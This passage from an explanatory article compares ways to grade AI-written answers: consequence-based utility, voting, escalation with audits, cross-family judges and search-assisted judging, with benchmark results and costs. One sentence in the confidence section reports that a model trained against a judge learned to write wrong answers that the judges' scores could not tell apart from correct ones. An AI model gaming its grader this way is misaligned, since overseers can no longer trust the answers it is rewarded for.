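The researchers call this consequence-based utility. The model only answers the related questions and a program marks its answers, so the model never has to decide whether the candidate is correct.

To test the method, mathematicians wrote 192 problems with solutions, made up of 70 original research-level questions and 122 variants. Thirty-eight of the originals could not be solved by any model tested in early 2026. For each original, the researchers collected nine model-written solutions, four correct and five wrong, and checked the final answers and the reasoning by hand. One question reduces to counting certain "cells" in an algebraic structure called D8. One of the wrong solutions makes this reduction but then counts a different kind of object, getting 170 instead of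 11,504. A related question asks for the same count in another structure, E7, where the same mistake would also give a wrong number.

Each of four open models scored candidates from 1 to 10 as a judge, using a recompute prompt, and also answered the related questions. Both methods used 64 runs, so the comparison is fair in terms of computation. In the table, "top choice" is how often the highest-scoring solution was correct. "Ranking" is how often a correct solution outscored a wrong one, where chance is 50%.

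| Model | Top choice, judge | Top choice, utility | Ranking, judge | Ranking, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |

The best reward model, which writes a critique before giving a score, reached 65.4% and 67.9%. Two reward models specialized in mathematics ranked the pairs correctly 20.8% and 34.1% of the time, so they tended to prefer the wrong solutions.

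Judging did better than utility on some measures. Qwen3-235B placed 80.0% of the correct solutions in its top five as a judge and 74.2% by utility. GPT-OSS-20B gave correct solutions a higher average score than wrong ones on 82.9% of questions as a judge and 75.7% by utility. Utility's largest gains over judging came on the experts' own solutions, which are often terse. GPT-OSS-120B scored these above the average wrong solution 48.6% of the time as a judge and 82.9% by utility.

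On the questions a model could hardly ever solve, its scores as a judge barely separated correct candidates from incorrect ones, but utility still separated them. Utility loses its advantage when the related questions are too easy, because the model answers them correctly whichever candidate it has read. On a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was correct 93.5% of the time when it judged the candidates and 85.6% when it ranked them by utility. Related questions that are too hard don't work either, because no candidate helps enough.

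The method therefore still requires an answer key, but for neighboring questions of suitable difficulty. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each set of one question, up to two variants, and their solutions, and they concede that getting verified variants can be nearly as hard as getting the original answer. As a cheaper alternative, they had Gemini 3 Pro write variants and kept those for which three frontier models agreed on the answer. GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was then correct 72.1% of the time when selected by utility and 45.0% of the time when the model acted as a judge. But a model judge, not an expert, had labeled those candidates, and three models can agree on a wrong answer.

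The method may also fail to distinguish a correct candidate from one with the right approach but an arithmetic slip in its last line, because both could help equally with the related questions. Every question in the main test had a known answer, so the method's accuracy on problems nobody has solved is untested.

### Solving several times and voting

A judge that sometimes solves a question can try it several times and adopt its most common answer. Suppose each attempt is independently right with probability p, and all wrong attempts give the same answer. The majority of three attempts is then right with probability

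3p² − 2p³

If the wrong attempts all give the same answer, a majority vote over three attempts raises an accuracy of 0.9 to 0.97 but lowers an accuracy of one third to 0.26. If the wrong attempts all differ and ties are broken at random, the vote raises an accuracy of one third to 0.41, and more attempts raise it further. Voting therefore helps only when the correct answer is the most common one, even if it makes up less than half of the attempts. Claude Opus 4.8's failed attempts at Gozel's interval task shared a misunderstanding, so they looked more like the first case.

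Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured this limit in published records of models that had attempted the same problems many times:

| Model and problems | One attempt | Vote | At least one attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

The first two rows use 10,000 attempts per problem and the last uses 256. On MATH-500, the vote stopped improving after about 64 attempts, although a correct answer had appeared for 88% of the problems. Extra attempts do harm when the model's most common answer is wrong, because the right answer may win by luck in a small sample but almost never in a large one. These are small, old models, and stronger ones would score higher, but voting among any model's own attempts has the same limit.

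Adding other models brings in less new information than their number suggests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.591, so by the formula for correlated judges, 30 estimates from different models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Two estimates from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 of those are equivalent to about 1.1.

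### Accept, escalate and audit

A judge that can't be trusted on every question can still save work if someone else handles the cases it is likely to get wrong. Under a three-way rule, the grader accepts a candidate answer that matches the judge's blind solution, sends every mismatch to a person or a stronger solver, and has a person audit a random sample of the matches.

The error formulas from earlier show the cost. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, half of them correct, and whoever receives the mismatches always decides them correctly:

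| Solve accuracy | Chance that two wrong answers coincide | Accepted | Escalated | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 460 | 540 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 480 | 520 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 260 | 740 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 380 | 620 | 180 |

Escalation prevents the judge from rejecting any correct candidates, where it would otherwise reject 50 at a solve accuracy of 0.9 and 300 at 0.4. The remaining errors occur when the judge and the candidate make the same mistake. Escalation takes a lot of human work, since even the judge with 0.9 accuracy sends more than half of the candidates to a person, and most of those are wrong. The work falls sharply when several candidates answer the same question, because the person only has to answer it once to produce a reference for all of them.

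Only the audit can reveal shared mistakes. In the first row, a random sample of 100 matches would contain at least one of the 10 wrong answers about 92% of the time. To avoid anchoring, the auditor should solve each question before seeing the answer that the judge and the candidate agree on. If the system selects or trains on accepted answers, the sample should come from the answers it keeps, because selection concentrates shared mistakes there.

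Published systems mostly escalate when confidence is low rather than when there is a mismatch. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used JEV, a decision model that gives a probability with its verdict, and passed uncertain comparisons to GPT-6 Astra. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 cost $12.18. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the combination escalated 31%, cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone and was 0.9 points more accurate. On two new sets of harder questions about correctness, it escalated 74%, matched GPT-6's accuracy and cost only a quarter less. The researchers recommend setting the confidence threshold on about 100 labeled examples from the task.

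Confident mistakes never reach the stronger judge. On JudgeBench, JEV was wrong on 7 of the 123 pairs where its confidence was at least 0.9. Escalating those cases might not help much either. Across three benchmarks, JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of the 2,332 items where JEV had full confidence. Some of their shared errors were actually faulty labels, but a stronger model does not replace a human audit.

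Confidence can also be useless when no judge knows the answer. On 200 general replies with no reference, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels about invented facts only 54% to 56% of the time, close to chance, yet their average confidence was 0.91 to 0.96. Training a model against a judge creates a similar problem. Zhou found no fixed threshold on the judges' scores that separated correct answers from the wrong ones a model had learned to write. In that setting, it is safer to accept an answer because it matches a blind solution.

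### Choosing another solver or giving it tools

If the judge's mistakes coincide with the candidate's, one option is a solver from another model family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, both as solvers and as judges of one another's answers. They measured the benefit of a judge as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

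Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, larger for answers from their own family, and largest for those from other families. The more a judge's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger models tended to be better at judging other families' answers but no better at improving their own. One reason may be that stronger models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and in 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

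Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in tests of factual knowledge. A judge can often check a calculation it might not have produced itself, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

The judges in this study saw the answer before they wrote anything, so part of the family effect may be a preference for familiar reasoning, which blind solving would remove. The evidence that models from the same family make similar errors is weaker. In the study of numerical estimates, errors were not clearly more similar within families than between them. Kim and colleagues did find a family effect, but company, architecture, size and accuracy together explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in how often two models shared a wrong answer. Choosing a solver from a different family than the candidate model is a sensible default, but a better basis for the choice is a labeled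 sample that shows how often each possible solver gets the questions right and how often it repeats the candidate's mistakes.

Tools can give a solver information that no model family has memorized. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let a judge accept its own verdict when its uncertainty was low. Otherwise, the judge searched the web using only the question, judged again with the top three results, and abstained if it was still unsure. They set both uncertainty thresholds on 1,000 labeled examples to keep the error rate among the verdicts the judge gave below a chosen limit.

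With a limit of 20%, Qwen3-8B could grade 7% of its own answers to NQ-Open questions without search and 82% with it. When it graded answers from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, search raised the share only from 22% to 47%. Stricter limits left most answers for people to grade. At 5%, the judge graded almost no answers on NQ-Open and 12% of Qwen3-8B's answers on the easier TriviaQA. Search made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

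Measured error rates stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, candidate model and dataset. However, a small model produced the labels by comparing answers with references, so the guarantee covers only agreement with those labels, which may be wrong where the reference lists are incomplete. A tool also helps only if it can supply the answer. Passages from the literature hardly helped Opus 5.5 with statistics about solar cells, but a solver that could query the underlying database might have calculated them.

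### The price of a solution and of a reference

At the price Gozel paid for Opus 4.8's solutions to small programming tasks, one blind solution costs about 1.25 pence and a vote over three attempts costs 3.75 pence. An expert package for one of Son and colleagues' research problems costs about $600, which is $37.50 per candidate if 16 candidates share it and 60 cents if 1,000 do. The tasks are very different, so these figures indicate only the scale, but a model's solution will nearly always be cheaper than an expert's, however many candidates share the expert's.

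The reference adds correctness, which is worth more the more often people reuse the reference. Suppose a judge solves 90% of its questions and each question has 1,000 candidates, half of them correct. The judge rejects 500 correct candidates on every question it fails, an average of 50 per question over the whole set. With two candidates per question, the average is 0.1. A one-off user request rarely justifies an expert's time, but a benchmark or training set often does, especially if the expert only has to check a model-written answer.

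Consequence-based scoring takes a lot of compute, and the amount grows with the number of candidates. At 64 runs of about 3,200 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B generated roughly 204,000 tokens for each candidate. Son and colleagues found that eight runs came close to the same scores, which would cut this to about 25,000. The method would still need a source of related questions and their answers.
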